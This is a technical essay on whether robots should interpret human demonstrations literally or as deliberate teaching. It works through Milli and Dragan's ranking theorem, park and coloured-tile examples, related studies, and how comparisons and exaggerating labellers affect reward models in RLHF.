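A robot that assumes its user is teaching is more useful when the user does teach, but the designer seldom knows whether the user will. In the park example with α = 1, a pragmatic learner that sees a commuter take the pavement puts the probability of a ban at 4/5 when it should be 2/3. A literal learner that sees a teacher take the pavement makes the opposite error and puts it at 2/3 when it should be 4/5.

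The first mistake may lead the robot to walk around a lawn it was free to cross, and the second may lead it to cross a lawn it should have avoided. Milli and Dragan prove a ranking of the two mistakes that holds in any common-payoff game, where the human and the robot receive the same payoff. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on how much the shortcut saves or how much harm trespassing does.

### The ranking and its proof

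Let U(H, R) be the average payoff when the human follows policy H and the learner follows policy R. The payoff could be the reward the learner later earns, as in an assistance game, or the accuracy of its guess about the reward function. H₀ is the literal demonstrator and R₀ is the literal learner, while H₁ is the pedagogic demonstrator and R₁ is the pragmatic learner.

A learner's *best response* to a human is a policy that does at least as well with that human as any other policy. R₀ is a best response to H₀, and R₁ is a best response to H₁. The human only has to make an *improving response*, meaning that teaching the literal learner works at least as well as doing the task in front of it. The human can be irrational as long as this condition holds.

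The ranking is then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

and the proof takes one step for each inequality.

1. R₁ is a best response to H₁, so a pedagogic demonstrator does at least as well with the pragmatic learner as with the literal one.
2. H₁ is an improving response to R₀, so the literal learner does at least as well with a pedagogic demonstrator as with a literal one.
3. R₀ is a best response to H₀, so a literal demonstrator does at least as well with the literal learner as with the pragmatic one.

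The two mismatched pairs rank second and last. A literal learner paired with a teacher therefore does as well as or better than a pragmatic learner paired with someone who isn't teaching. The proof also works at higher levels of reasoning, for any human and learner and the pair one level above them.

### The ranking in the park

To quantify the ranking, let the payoff be the natural logarithm of the probability the learner gives to the truth. A learner that is certain of the truth gets 0, and one that has seen nothing and gives each hypothesis probability 1/2 gets −0.693. A learner maximises its expected payoff by reporting its actual posterior, so both learners are best responses to the humans they expect.

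Take the pragmatic learner and the literal demonstrator. Half the time the grass is forbidden, the person takes the pavement, and the learner scores ln(4/5) = −0.223. A quarter of the time the grass is allowed but the person takes the pavement anyway, and the learner scores ln(1/5) = −1.609. In the remaining quarter the person crosses the grass and the learner scores 0. The average is −0.514. The same calculation for the other pairs, with α = 1 throughout, gives

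| | Literal learner | Pragmatic learner |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedagogic demonstrator** | −0.340 | −0.313 |
| **Literal demonstrator** | −0.477 | −0.514 |

This is the order the theorem requires. Changing the learner makes much less difference than changing the demonstrator, because a demonstrator who is allowed on the grass uses it three times in four when teaching and half the time otherwise.

If only the learner's best guess counts, the two learners do equally well. Both guess "forbidden" after a pavement crossing and "allowed" after a grass crossing, so both are right 75 per cent of the time with a literal demonstrator and 87.5 per cent with a pedagogic one. They differ only in how confident they are, which doesn't affect this payoff.

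### What a designer can conclude

The literal learner does have the better worst case. Its lower score in the table is −0.477, compared with −0.514 for the pragmatic learner. By the theorem, this holds in general for these two kinds of human, because the literal learner never scores below U(H₀, R₀) and the pragmatic learner can do no better than that with a literal demonstrator. A designer who knows nothing about the users and wants to protect against the worst case has a reason to choose the literal learner.

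The theorem doesn't show that wrongly making the literal assumption does less harm than wrongly making the pragmatic one, because the two mismatches involve different people. The literal learner with a teacher scores 0.174 more than the pragmatic learner with a commuter, but 0.137 of that gap comes from replacing the commuter with a teacher, who provides better evidence. The other 0.037 comes from replacing the pragmatic learner with the literal one, which is the only one of these changes the designer can make.

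For a given user, what matters is how much the wrong learner loses compared with the right one. The pragmatic learner loses 0.037 with a commuter, and the literal learner loses 0.027 with a teacher. If a share p of users teach, the pragmatic learner has the higher average score when

0.027 p > 0.037 (1 − p)

With unrounded figures, this means p must be above about 57 per cent. This calculation applies Milli and Dragan's definitions to the park, but they do not make it themselves. The threshold changes with the details of the example.

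One such detail is how selective the learner expects the teacher to be. Suppose the learner always has the right α for the people who do teach:

| α | Pragmatic learner's gain with a teacher | Pragmatic learner's loss with a commuter | Share of teachers it needs to win on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.037 | above 57% |
| 2 | 0.090 | 0.170 | above 65% |
| 3 | 0.145 | 0.382 | above 73% |
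| no limit | 0.203 | infinite | 100% |

As teachers become more selective, the learner gains more by correctly assuming teaching, but the loss from wrongly assuming it grows faster. In the bottom row, the pragmatic learner is certain of a ban after one pavement crossing. If the commuter was allowed on the grass and happened to take the pavement, the learner has given the truth a probability of zero, and the penalty under the log score is infinite. So a designer who wants a pragmatic learner has a reason to assume less selective teaching than the evidence suggests.

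The threshold can also fall well below one half. Suppose the learners are scored by the reward the robot earns on one errand of its own instead of by the log score, with the earlier penalty of 2 for forbidden grass and a shortcut across the lawn that saves 1.5 units. After seeing a person cross on the pavement, only the literal learner takes the shortcut. On average, the pragmatic learner earns 0.0625 more than the literal one if the person was teaching and 0.125 less if the person was not. It therefore does better overall only if more than two-thirds of people are teaching, which means fewer than one-third are not.

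If the shortcut instead saves 1.4 units, the two learners still make the same choices, but the pragmatic learner loses less by being cautious. It gains 0.125 with a teacher and loses only 0.05 with a commuter, so it does better on average if more than 29 per cent of people teach. The loss from wrongly assuming random sampling is now two and a half times the loss from wrongly assuming teaching. The ranking still holds, with payoffs of 0.525, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.35, and the literal learner still has the better worst case. The ranking alone therefore can't establish a general rule about which wrong assumption loses more, because both parks satisfy it but the larger loss comes from a different assumption in each.

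Keeping the person fixed also helps when comparing deeper levels of reasoning. Suppose the demonstrator is an ordinary teacher with α = 1. The literal learner assumes one level too few and scores −0.340. A learner that expects the teacher to be addressing a pragmatic learner assumes one level too many. It assigns probability 6/7 to a ban after a pavement crossing and scores −0.320, compared with −0.313 for the learner that gets the level right. So overestimating this teacher by one level lowers the log score less than underestimating them by one. The learner that overestimates the teacher would score −0.564 with a commuter, worse than any pair in the first table.

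### When teaching makes things worse

The second step of the proof rests on an assumption about people, that trying to teach never leaves a literal learner worse off. The usual formula for a teacher doesn't guarantee it. Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, studied the same kind of equations in the theory of language, where a speaker picks words for a listener as a teacher picks examples for a learner. Other researchers had conjectured that each round of reasoning makes communication more successful. Zaslavsky and colleagues proved that each round instead raises, or at least never lowers, a different quantity:

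(randomness of the speaker's choices) + α × (expected success)

Expected success is again the log score, leaving aside any penalty on the words themselves. The randomness is the conditional entropy of the speaker's choices, which is highest when the speaker chooses evenly among the words. The listener's update doesn't change the speaker's choices, so it can't lower expected success. The speaker's update can lower it while still raising the total, by making the choices more random. In one example with three meanings and three words, expected success rose over the rounds with α = 1.2 and fell with α = 0.9.

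They also show that success can't fall if the speaker starts out as random as the meanings of the words allow. The literal demonstrator in the park meets this condition by splitting evenly between the good routes, which is why teaching helps in the simple park even when α is low.

The literal assumption stops being safe once people make slips. In the earlier noisy version of the park, someone who is not allowed on the grass walks on it about 5 per cent of the time. A teacher with α = 1 still raises the literal learner's average score, from −0.55 to −0.51. With α = 0.5, though, a teacher who is not allowed on the grass walks on it 27 per cent of the time, and the literal learner's score falls to −0.71. A pragmatic learner that expects this teacher but gets a commuter scores −0.59, so the literal learner now has the lower worst-case score, the reverse of the result without slips.

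People who teach this badly may be rare, since the formula that generates their lessons ignores the penalty for trespassing. But finding out whether a user's lessons help a literal learner requires studying users, because it can't be derived from the mathematics.

The first and third steps hold only if each learner responds as well as possible to the human it expects. Some learners called "pragmatic" don't. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, trained a simulated robot arm to stack blocks from a simulated teacher's demonstrations. Their learner earns an extra reward whenever it can infer its goal from its own movements, and it then uses its own policy to interpret the teacher's demonstrations. Pairing it with a pedagogical teacher sped up learning. But it has no model of how a teacher chooses demonstrations,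 so the ranking can't be used to predict how well it would learn from a teacher who simply does the task.

### When both expect a lesson but disagree about the details

In the ranking, the learner is either exactly right about the human or wrong about whether the human is teaching. In a milder kind of misspecification, the learner knows the human is teaching, but the two disagree about which hypotheses are plausible or how well an example fits each one.

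*A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) studies teachers and learners who reason about each other until their answers stop changing. It proves that the teacher's choices and the learner's interpretations change continuously with the prior and with the table of how well each example fits each hypothesis. A small enough disagreement about either therefore does only a little harm.

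This reassurance weakens as the teacher and learner become more selective. They might have two concepts and two examples that fit both almost equally. The teacher thinks the first example fits concept A slightly better (0.51 against 0.49), and the learner thinks it fits concept B better by the same amount. With α = 1, both treat the examples as nearly uninformative, and the learner is right about half the time, no better than guessing. As α grows without limit, each treats its tiny preference as decisive, and because their preferences are opposite, the learner ends up always wrong. Wang and colleagues prove that large values of α amplify disagreements in general, and their simulations show the same loss of robustness.

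They also compared full convergence with a single step of reasoning, which is closer to what most robotics models use. In simulations with 100 hypotheses and 100 examples, they altered 3 per cent of the entries in one party's table. As the alterations grew, the pairs that reasoned to convergence kept communicating better than those that took one step. Both members of each pair reasoned to the same depth, however, so the result doesn't show that robots should reason more deeply than the people teaching them. If a robot in the park reasoned to convergence about a person who stopped after one step, its extra confidence would be unjustified.

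If a literal learner really is watching random samples, more examples will eventually correct an initial disagreement. As long as it starts with some belief in the truth and has the right likelihood model, enough examples will convince it, whatever the rest of its prior. Wang, Wang and Shafto (2020), in *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference*, asked whether the same is true when a teacher picks each new example based on what the learner should believe by then, and the learner interprets the example as chosen that way.

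When the teacher and learner start from the same prior and the same table of examples and hypotheses, the learner also converges on the truth, usually faster than it would from random samples. Wang and colleagues compared long-run learning rates on randomly generated tables. The cooperative pair was faster on average at every table size they tried, and for square tables with more than 17 rows, it was faster in all 100 million samples.

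A mismatch in the prior can do lasting damage to this pair, however. The teacher tracks the learner's belief by calculation, without checking it. If the calculation starts from the wrong prior, the teacher may decide that the learner is convinced when it is not. From then on the teacher has no reason to prefer one example over another and picks almost evenly, and the learner's average belief in the truth stops rising. From simulations with three and four hypotheses, Wang and colleagues conjecture that if the two priors differ by less than ε, the learner's eventual success rate is above

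1 − ε / (teacher's prior for the true hypothesis)

For a true hypothesis with a prior of 1/2 and a mismatch of up to 0.05, the lower bound is 90 per cent. This is encouraging for small mismatches, but more examples don't remove the remaining failures.

They also tried a grid with goals in the two far corners, like the park with two gates, and set the learner's discount factor 0.1 too high or too low. Both kinds of learner performed well, but the cooperative one was "relatively less stable". None of these tests paired a cooperative learner with someone choosing at random, so they don't measure the mistake that Milli and Dragan ranked last. They show, however, that a learner can correctly assume it is being taught and still make errors that would fade for a literal learner as it saw more random samples.

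### Does a pragmatic robot leave people more control?

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac respond to Milli and Dragan by arguing that a pragmatic robot gives people more control even if its model of them is wrong.

In their block-building task, a literal robot that starts with a belief of 0.2 in the low shape completes the tall shape whatever the person does. With the same starting belief, a person who knows how the pragmatic robot interprets each block can get it to complete either shape.

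However, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac don't report a test of the pragmatic robot with a human who ignores it. The payoffs in their example are enough to work out what would happen. Someone who wants the tall shape and thinks only of the building puts the next block at the side half the time. The pragmatic robot takes this as a request for the low shape, and they end up with the wrong one. Suppose a fifth of people want the low shape, as the robot believes, and that everyone acts precisely. The team then builds the right shape this often:

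| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Person teaches** | 80% | 100% |
| **Person ignores the robot** | 80% | 60% |

These figures also fit the ranking, with a tie in the middle. The pragmatic robot does better on average if more than half of people teach. That threshold rises to 78 per cent if only a tenth of people want the low shape, because the literal robot's fixed plan then suits nine people in ten.

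The two robots also fail different people. The literal robot fails everyone who wants the low shape, and they can do nothing about it in the time available. The pragmatic robot fails half of those who want the tall shape and don't realise that the robot will treat a side block as a message. They could have avoided this by putting the block on top, but they would have had to know how the robot interprets its user's choices, and a person who is thinking only about the building doesn't know that.

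Lazarski and Fernández Fisac are right that a literal robot can leave a person with no way to correct it, and a ranking of average payoffs doesn't reveal this. But their argument doesn't establish that a pragmatic robot will do what an untrained user wants. A robot that changes its plan in response to a deliberate signal can also change it in response to an accidental one. A designer could make the outcome the user wants more likely by telling users how the robot will interpret their actions, or by leaving time to undo a mistake. The last block of a four-block task leaves no time for that.

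Milli and Dragan instead recommend working on making robots easier to teach, and suggest that simpler robots may be better if they have this advantage. In the park, a user who starts teaching raises the literal learner's score from −0.477 to −0.340, without the learner having to detect the change.

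## Both assumptions tested on human demonstrations

According to the ranking theorem, the pragmatic learner does better when people teach, as long as it has the right model of how they teach. Milli and Dragan tested that condition by running both learners on the coloured-tile demonstrations, in which some people only crossed the grid and others also tried to show an observer which colours were safe.

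### The best guess out of eight

On this grid, each step on an unsafe colour lost the player 2 points. Both learners started by giving each of the eight possible reward functions a probability of 1/8, then watched a demonstration move by move and updated these probabilities by Bayes' rule. They then guessed the reward function with the highest posterior probability, and Milli and Dragan counted how often the guess was right. A random guess would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

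The literal learner used the Boltzmann rule at each step, and the pragmatic learner used the version of the teaching model with a bonus for informing the observer. Milli and Dragan took the parameters from *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, where Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018) had picked values that made simulated paths look like human ones. Ho and colleagues had also compared the teaching model with a version in which the observer learns almost nothing from actions. The teaching model fitted significantly better for seven of the eight reward functions among people showing the task, but for only one among people doing it.

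With real people, the four pairs came out in this order, from most to least accurate:

1. literal learner, people asked to teach
2. pragmatic learner, people asked to teach
3. literal learner, people just doing the task
4. pragmatic learner, people just doing the task

The literal learner with a teacher did best, and the pragmatic learner with a non-teacher did worst. The difference between these two mismatched pairs was statistically significant and in the direction the theorem predicts. The theorem also predicts that the pragmatic learner with a teacher will do best, but that pair came second, though Milli and Dragan found no significant difference between it and the top pair.

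The literal learner was more accurate with people who were trying to teach than with people who weren't. This supports the theorem's assumption that human teaching doesn't leave a literal learner worse off. The other assumption, that the pragmatic learner is a best response to real teachers, failed. Milli and Dragan confirmed this by replacing the people with simulated demonstrators who followed the two models exactly. With simulated teachers, the pragmatic learner beat the literal one and was right almost every time.

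Milli and Dragan conclude that the robot should be literal whether or not the person is teaching. This makes sense on this grid because the pragmatic learner had no measurable advantage when its assumption was right and did worse when it was wrong. But the data come from about 30 people asked to teach, one layout and one set of parameters. The data are stronger evidence that pragmatic learning failed to help than that it did harm.

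### When some of the teachers don't teach

Milli and Dragan's first explanation was that some people in the teaching group taught only some of the time or not at all. They checked which model described each person better. The literal model was better for 89.7 per cent of those just doing the task, but the teaching model was better for only 70.0 per cent of those asked to teach. With about 30 people in that group, sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from roughly 52 to 83 per cent.

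They then simulated a teaching group in which only 70 per cent of the demonstrations followed the teaching model and the rest were literal. The pragmatic learner's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 per cent, while the literal learner's hardly changed. If the pragmatic learner was right on nearly all the demonstrations that followed the teaching model, it must have been right on only about two-thirds of the literal ones.

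People might also switch between teaching and doing within a single demonstration. To allow for this, Milli and Dragan supposed that each move comes from the teaching model with probability w and from the literal model otherwise:

P(a | s, R) = w × P_teaching(a | s, R) + (1 − w) × P_literal(a | s, R)

For the teaching group as a whole, the best value of w was 0.5, but even a w of 0.01 or 0.99 fitted far better than either pure model. This is probably because the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its moves, so a single move to which a pure model gives a probability near zero can ruin its fit. Suppose the teaching model gives a move a probability of one in a million, while the literal model gives it 1/2. Mixing in 1 per cent of the literal model raises the probability of that move about 5,000-fold, and lowers the probability of any other move by at most 1 per cent.

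The best values of w for individuals varied widely and tended to fall into two clusters. This variation affected the pragmatic learner's accuracy more than the average value of w did. When every simulated person had a w of 0.5, the pragmatic learner was right 97 per cent of the time, presumably because even a demonstration that is only half teaching usually contains enough informative moves. When simulated people had the values of w that Milli and Dragan had estimated for real individuals, its accuracy fell to 90 per cent. The literal learner was again unaffected.

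This explains only part of the result. Even at 90 per cent, the pragmatic learner was more accurate than the literal one in simulation, but it had no advantage with real people. Milli and Dragan conclude that people depart from the teaching model in other ways, which the researchers could not identify, and that these affect the literal learner less. They consider this a stronger reason to choose the literal learner than its robustness to a mixture of teachers and non-teachers.

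Some of these departures may affect the 70 per cent figure, because a person who teaches in a way the model doesn't expect can look more like a literal demonstrator than a pedagogic one. The other 30 per cent may therefore still have been trying to teach, as instructed.

People may, for example, have imagined a different observer. In the 2018 parameters, the teacher imagines a literal observer who expects very noisy behaviour (β of about 1/3). Suppose an orange tile and a white tile are otherwise equally good next steps. This observer expects someone to step on the orange tile half the time if orange is safe and 34 per cent of the time if it carries a 2-point penalty. One step therefore multiplies the odds that orange is safe by only about 1.5, and it takes seven independent steps to reach odds of 15 to 1. A person who thinks one visit is enough will stop much sooner, and a learner that expects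 many repetitions could then mistake a clear lesson for a half-hearted one.

### Predicting behaviour and inferring rewards

Milli and Dragan tried to give the pragmatic learner a better model of people by using the mixture as its likelihood model. The mixture predicted the teaching group's moves much better than the pure teaching model did, but the learner's estimates of the reward were no more accurate.

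To explain how this can happen, they distinguish two ways of scoring a model m of human behaviour. Take a set of n observations, each consisting of a true reward function Rᵢ and the behaviour xᵢ that it led to. Then

predictive likelihood = Π m(xᵢ | Rᵢ)

inferential likelihood = Π [ m(xᵢ | Rᵢ) P(Rᵢ) / Σ m(xᵢ | R) P(R) ]

Both products run over the n observations, and the sum runs over all candidate reward functions. Predictive likelihood is high when the model assigns high probability to the observed behaviour, given the true reward. Inferential likelihood is high when a learner using the model would assign high probability to the true reward, given the behaviour. A robot trying to learn what someone wants needs high inferential likelihood, but a model can have higher predictive likelihood than another model and still have lower inferential likelihood.

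Milli and Dragan prove this with an example of nine observations. We can apply it to the park by adding a road around the outside as a third route. Walking on the grass is allowed on three of the walks and forbidden on the other six. Two models make the same predictions about what people do when the grass is allowed, but different predictions when it is forbidden.

| | Crosses the grass | Takes the pavement | Takes the road |
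|---|---|---|---|
| Observed walks, grass allowed | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Observed walks, grass forbidden | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Both models, grass allowed | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 1, grass forbidden | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2, grass forbidden | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The predictive likelihood of the walks is (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, or about 0.0033, under Model 1 and (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵, or about 0.0008, under Model 2. The walks are therefore four times as likely under Model 1.

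Inference is another matter. Under either model, someone who crosses the grass must be allowed on it and someone who takes the road must not be, so only the three pavement walks are ambiguous. With equal priors, Model 1 gives each hypothesis a probability of 1/2 after a pavement walk, so its inferential likelihood is (1/2)³ = 0.125. Model 2 gives a ban a probability of 2/3. It is right about two of the pavement walks and wrong about the other, which gives it an inferential likelihood of 1/3 × (2/3)² = 0.148. (The paper prints the last power as 3 instead of 2. That would reverse the result, but there are only two such walks.)

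Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly but loses because of the prior. Both learners start with even odds of a ban, but a ban was in force on six of the nine walks, and Model 2's mistake about behaviour happens to make up for this. If both started with a probability of 2/3 for a ban, Model 1 would win by 0.148 to 0.128.

The same thing can't have happened with the tiles, because everyone demonstrated all eight reward functions, so an even prior was correct. But when both models are imperfect, the one that predicts better can infer worse even with the right prior. Suppose nine walkers in ten pass a pond on its left, whatever the rule about the grass. One learner's model includes this habit but wrongly treats a commuter as teaching, with α = 1. The other's gives both sides equal probability but correctly treats the commuter as just crossing the park. The first learner predicts walks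 better, by about 0.30 per walk on the log scale. But the probability of passing on a given side is the same under both hypotheses, so it cancels out of Bayes' rule. The first learner therefore has the same average log score as the pragmatic learner, −0.514, which is worse than the second learner's −0.477.

Real demonstrations contain many such habits, and capturing them can greatly improve a model's fit without helping a robot infer the reward. Milli and Dragan suggest fitting models to maximise inferential likelihood directly, though they note that this is harder to compute because the denominator sums over every candidate reward function.

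### Why other studies found a benefit

Several other studies found that pragmatic learning helped, and they differ from this one in who taught, how the researchers scored the learners, or what "pragmatic" meant.

In their 2018 study, Ho and colleagues tested the model observers on simulated demonstrators instead of people, using 100 paths for each reward function and kind of demonstrator. The pragmatic observer assigned more probability to the correct answers than the literal one did. But the simulated teachers followed exactly the model that the pragmatic observer assumed, which is also the condition under which Milli and Dragan's pragmatic learner outperformed the literal one.

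The literal observer was also handicapped, because its version of the random-sampling assumption included far too much noise. The simulated people who were just doing the task had a β of 12.5, so they would almost never choose a dangerous tile over an equally convenient safe one. The literal observer assumed a β of 1/3, so it expected them to make that mistake about a third of the time. As a result, it learned less from each move than a well-calibrated literal observer would have.

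The conflict with *Communication in Action* is harder to explain, because there Ho and colleagues ran their model observers on human demonstrations, apparently the same ones that Milli and Dragan used. They report that the models showed the same general pattern as human observers, including a small benefit from expecting to be taught. If the demonstrations were the same, the conflict can't come from a difference in teachers, but it could come from a difference in scoring. Milli and Dragan counted correct best guesses, while Ho and colleagues averaged the probability that each observer gave to the correct answer for each colour.

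Average probability favours confident learners. The park shows how much this can matter, using a literal demonstrator and a pragmatic learner that wrongly expects a teacher with α = 1:

| How the learners are scored | Literal learner | Pragmatic learner |
|---|---|---|
| Share of best guesses that are right | 75% | 75% |
| Average log of the probability given to the truth | −0.477 | −0.514 |
| Average probability given to the truth | 0.67 | 0.70 |

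The pragmatic learner is wrong about the person, yet it scores higher than the literal learner on the last measure, average probability. Its extra confidence raises its score when the grass is forbidden and lowers it only mildly when the grass is allowed. The log score penalises confident mistakes more heavily, and best guesses ignore confidence. The ranking theorem doesn't guarantee the literal learner the higher average probability, because a learner maximises that measure by claiming certainty in whatever it considers most likely, rather than by reporting its actual posterior.

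Scoring each colour separately can also rank learners differently from scoring the whole reward function. Suppose one learner gets all three colours right in six demonstrations out of ten and two colours right in the other four. It gets about 87 per cent of the colours right but only 60 per cent of the reward functions. Another learner gets everything right seven times and everything wrong three times, so it scores 70 per cent on both measures. Which learner is better depends on whether a robot can use a partly correct answer. A robot that knows two safe colours can often find a path, though it may still step on the third.

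With the jumper tiles, showing the task raised the pragmatic observer's belief in the right answer by 0.11, compared with 0.08 for the literal observer. Human observers, however, had gained nothing with these tiles from knowing they were being taught.

Scoring is less likely to explain the benefits found in two studies with human teachers, Ouyang and Frank's study of text rules and Malik and colleagues' cooking pilot. The labelled examples of text rules served only to teach, whereas someone crossing a grid is also trying to reach a goal, so the learner has to separate the two motives. The people in the cooking pilot had to plan only two steps and knew which robot would interpret their actions as teaching.

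### Pragmatic learning without a model of the teacher

In the simulated block-stacking task of Caselles-Dupré and colleagues, the pragmatic learner did better whether or not the teacher was trying to teach. The task had 35 possible goals, described by which blocks are close together or stacked, and one arrangement could satisfy several goals. Suppose the red and green blocks start close together, with the blue one further away. A literal demonstrator might move blue next to red whether the goal is to bring those two together or all three. A pedagogic demonstrator moves red over to blue for the first goal, leaving green behind. In 500 deliberately ambiguous situations, the literal demonstrator produced ambiguous demonstrations 64 per cent of the time and the pedagogic one 9 per cent.

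The learners then inferred the goals of new demonstrations this accurately, depending on how many demonstrations of each goal they had trained with:

| Demonstrator and learner | 100 per goal | 500 per goal | 1,000 per goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal demonstrator, literal learner | 30.9% | 68.9% | 75.3% |
| Literal demonstrator, pragmatic learner | 61.3% | 76.3% | 76.0% |
| Pedagogic demonstrator, literal learner | 49.6% | 78.8% | 80.0% |
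| Pedagogic demonstrator, pragmatic learner | 69.2% | 82.2% | 84.7% |

With 100 demonstrations per goal, the pragmatic learner was about twice as accurate as the literal one when the demonstrator wasn't trying to teach. This doesn't contradict the theorem that a correctly specified literal learner can't do worse than a pragmatic one in that situation, because this learner wasn't pragmatic in Milli and Dragan's sense, and neither learner was correctly specified. Each interpreted the demonstrator's movements by estimating how likely its own policy would be to produce them for each goal. Early in training, that policy predicts a skilled demonstrator's movements poorly.

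The pragmatic learner received extra reward for inferring its own goals, which trained it to act differently for different goals. This apparently made its policy more useful for telling the demonstrator's goals apart. That improvement doesn't depend on whether the demonstrator is teaching. With a literal demonstrator, the pragmatic learner's advantage had almost disappeared by 1,000 demonstrations per goal.

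The teacher also told the learner whether each guess was right, and the learner stored only the demonstrations it had interpreted correctly, so a wrong inference didn't lead it to practise a demonstration under the wrong goal. On the coloured grid, nobody corrected the learners, so a pragmatic learner that read too much into an omission got the answer wrong. Such feedback could make it much safer to assume that demonstrations are deliberate teaching, but it requires someone who knows the goal and can say whether the robot has understood it.

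### How sensitive reward inference is to a wrong human model

A person teaching a literal learner is only one example of someone who doesn't fit the Boltzmann rule. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared learners that had a correct model of the person's irrationality with learners that always assumed Boltzmann rationality. With the correct model, some irrationalities made inference harder and others made it easier. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality hurt inference far more than any difference between the irrationalities did.

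In one example, a person looks only a few steps ahead and heads for a nearby reward without noticing a bigger one further off. A Boltzmann learner infers that the distant reward can't be much better than the near one. Nothing in the person's behaviour corrects this mistake, because they aren't trying to tell the learner anything.

Despite this finding, the literal learner did well on the coloured grid with people who were trying to teach, even though it also makes a Boltzmann assumption, which is wrong about teachers. A teacher departs from efficient behaviour in order to be understood, so the departures help the learner in a way that a short-sighted person's detours do not. For example, stepping on every safe colour wastes time, but a literal learner correctly takes each step as evidence that the colour is safe.

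The direction of an error can matter more than its size. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examined robots that are wrong about which options a person had. If a shopper picks a product in flashy packaging because they couldn't judge the cheaper one on its merits, a robot that assumes they compared the two will learn that they value the packaging. In the worst case, the robot interprets the person's feedback as the worst possible under their true reward, and moves strongly towards the opposite reward. The paper suggests that designers may be able to limit the damage by deliberately erring towards less harmful mistakes.

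A pragmatic learner can make this mistake about lessons as well as actions. Suppose purple tiles are safe, but the demonstrator never thinks to detour through them. A learner that assumes the demonstrator considered the detour as a possible lesson will take its absence as evidence that purple is dangerous. A literal learner that sees an efficient path avoiding purple has much less reason to conclude this. Following Milli and Dragan's advice to prefer the literal assumption therefore means choosing which kind of error to risk.

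Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied human models in general in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They showed that it is possible to construct tiny biases in behaviour that lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also identified assumptions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. They checked their theory on control tasks with simulated and human data.

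The Boltzmann rule illustrates how both results can hold. Suppose β = 1 and a person chooses between two actions. If they take the worse one once in 10,000 times, the learner infers that the actions differ in value by about 9.2. If they take it once in a million times, it infers a difference of about 13.8. The probabilities differ by less than 0.0001, but the inferred rewards differ by 4.6, and the gap grows without limit as the rarer mistake becomes rarer. Near an even split, the inferred difference is much less sensitive to the probabilities. Changing the probability of the better action from 0.50 to 0.51 changes it by only 0.04.

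Hong and colleagues' encouraging result is compatible with Milli and Dragan's nine observations. A proportional bound limits the damage that a model error of a given size can do, which is a reason to keep improving models of people. But it doesn't guarantee that, of two imperfect models, the one that predicts people better will also infer rewards better. A designer choosing between a literal and a pragmatic learner would do better to collect demonstrations from people whose goals are known and pick the learner that recovers those goals more accurately, even if the other predicts people's movements better.

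## Comparisons, ratings and written answers in reward modelling

Most of the people whose feedback trains a language model pick the better of two answers, some give ratings, and some write their own answers. Unlike the people on the coloured grid, they rarely demonstrate a task from start to finish. A learner needs a likelihood model for each kind of feedback, and each model is usually a form of the random-sampling assumption.

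### What a comparison tells the reward model

For comparisons, the usual likelihood model is Bradley-Terry, the two-option form of the Boltzmann rule. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, a labeller prefers A with probability

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

The formula depends only on the gap between the scores, so that gap can be estimated from labellers' choices. If they prefer A in a share p of comparisons, the best-fitting gap is ln(p / (1 − p)). In practice, one network has to score many answers, and training adjusts it to make the whole set of labels as probable as possible.

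Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) state the assumptions formally in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Each labeller receives a fixed set of pairs, and an honest labeller chooses at random, with probabilities the formula gives for that person's own scores. The formula does not account for what the model has already learned or what the labeller hopes the label will change.

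### A labeller who exaggerates

Suppose a chatbot's answers are too long, and a labeller sees pairs of answers that differ only in length. The labeller slightly prefers the shorter answers, with a true reward gap of 0.5. Someone who simply reported this preference would pick the shorter answer about 62 times in 100. But this labeller wants to make the chatbot less long-winded, so they pick the shorter answer 90 times in 100. Fitting a reward model to these choices gives a gap of ln(90/10) = 2.2, more than four times the true one.

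The inflated gap also affects comparisons between answers that differ in other ways. Suppose the labeller values a correct answer 1.5 points more than one with a factual mistake, and the reward model has learned this accurately from other labels. The labeller would choose a long, correct answer over a short, mistaken one, because 1.5 is more than the 0.5 points they give for being short. But the reward model scores the short, mistaken answer 0.7 points higher.

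A pragmatic learner that modelled the exaggeration could subtract 1.7 from the inferred gap and recover the true 0.5. But if the learner wrongly assumed that the labeller was teaching when they were only reporting, the same subtraction would turn a gap of 0.5 into −1.2, and the learner would infer that people prefer long answers when they actually prefer short ones.

The labeller may still get what they want by exaggerating. If RLHF's penalty for moving away from the original chatbot has a weight of 1, the best policy multiplies the original odds of a short answer by the exponential of the gap in scores. A chatbot that gave the short answer 20 per cent of the time would give it 29 per cent of the time under the true gap and 69 per cent under the exaggerated one. A labeller who wants mostly short answers therefore has a reason to exaggerate, even though it makes the scores wrong. They are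 teaching the chatbot how to behave, but the reward model is trained as if their labels measured how much they care.

### Who chooses what

A choice between two answers gives a labeller little room to teach. In the number game, a teacher with "even numbers" in mind could make the rule clear by saying 46. A labeller given a fixed pair has only two possible responses, and perhaps neither would make clear what the labeller values.

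Suppose the learner is deciding between two hypotheses, one that shorter answers score 1 point higher and the other that length doesn't matter. It starts with even odds and sees the labeller pick the shorter answer. A literal learner raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 0.59. A learner that used the teaching equations with α = 1 would raise it to 0.62. The teaching assumption makes very little difference here, though it made a large one when the teacher could choose among 50 even numbers.

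The equations also predict that a labeller who wanted to show that length doesn't matter would pick the longer answer 62 per cent of the time, because that counts most strongly against a preference for brevity. A person asked by a developer "Which answer is better?" has no obvious reason to do this.

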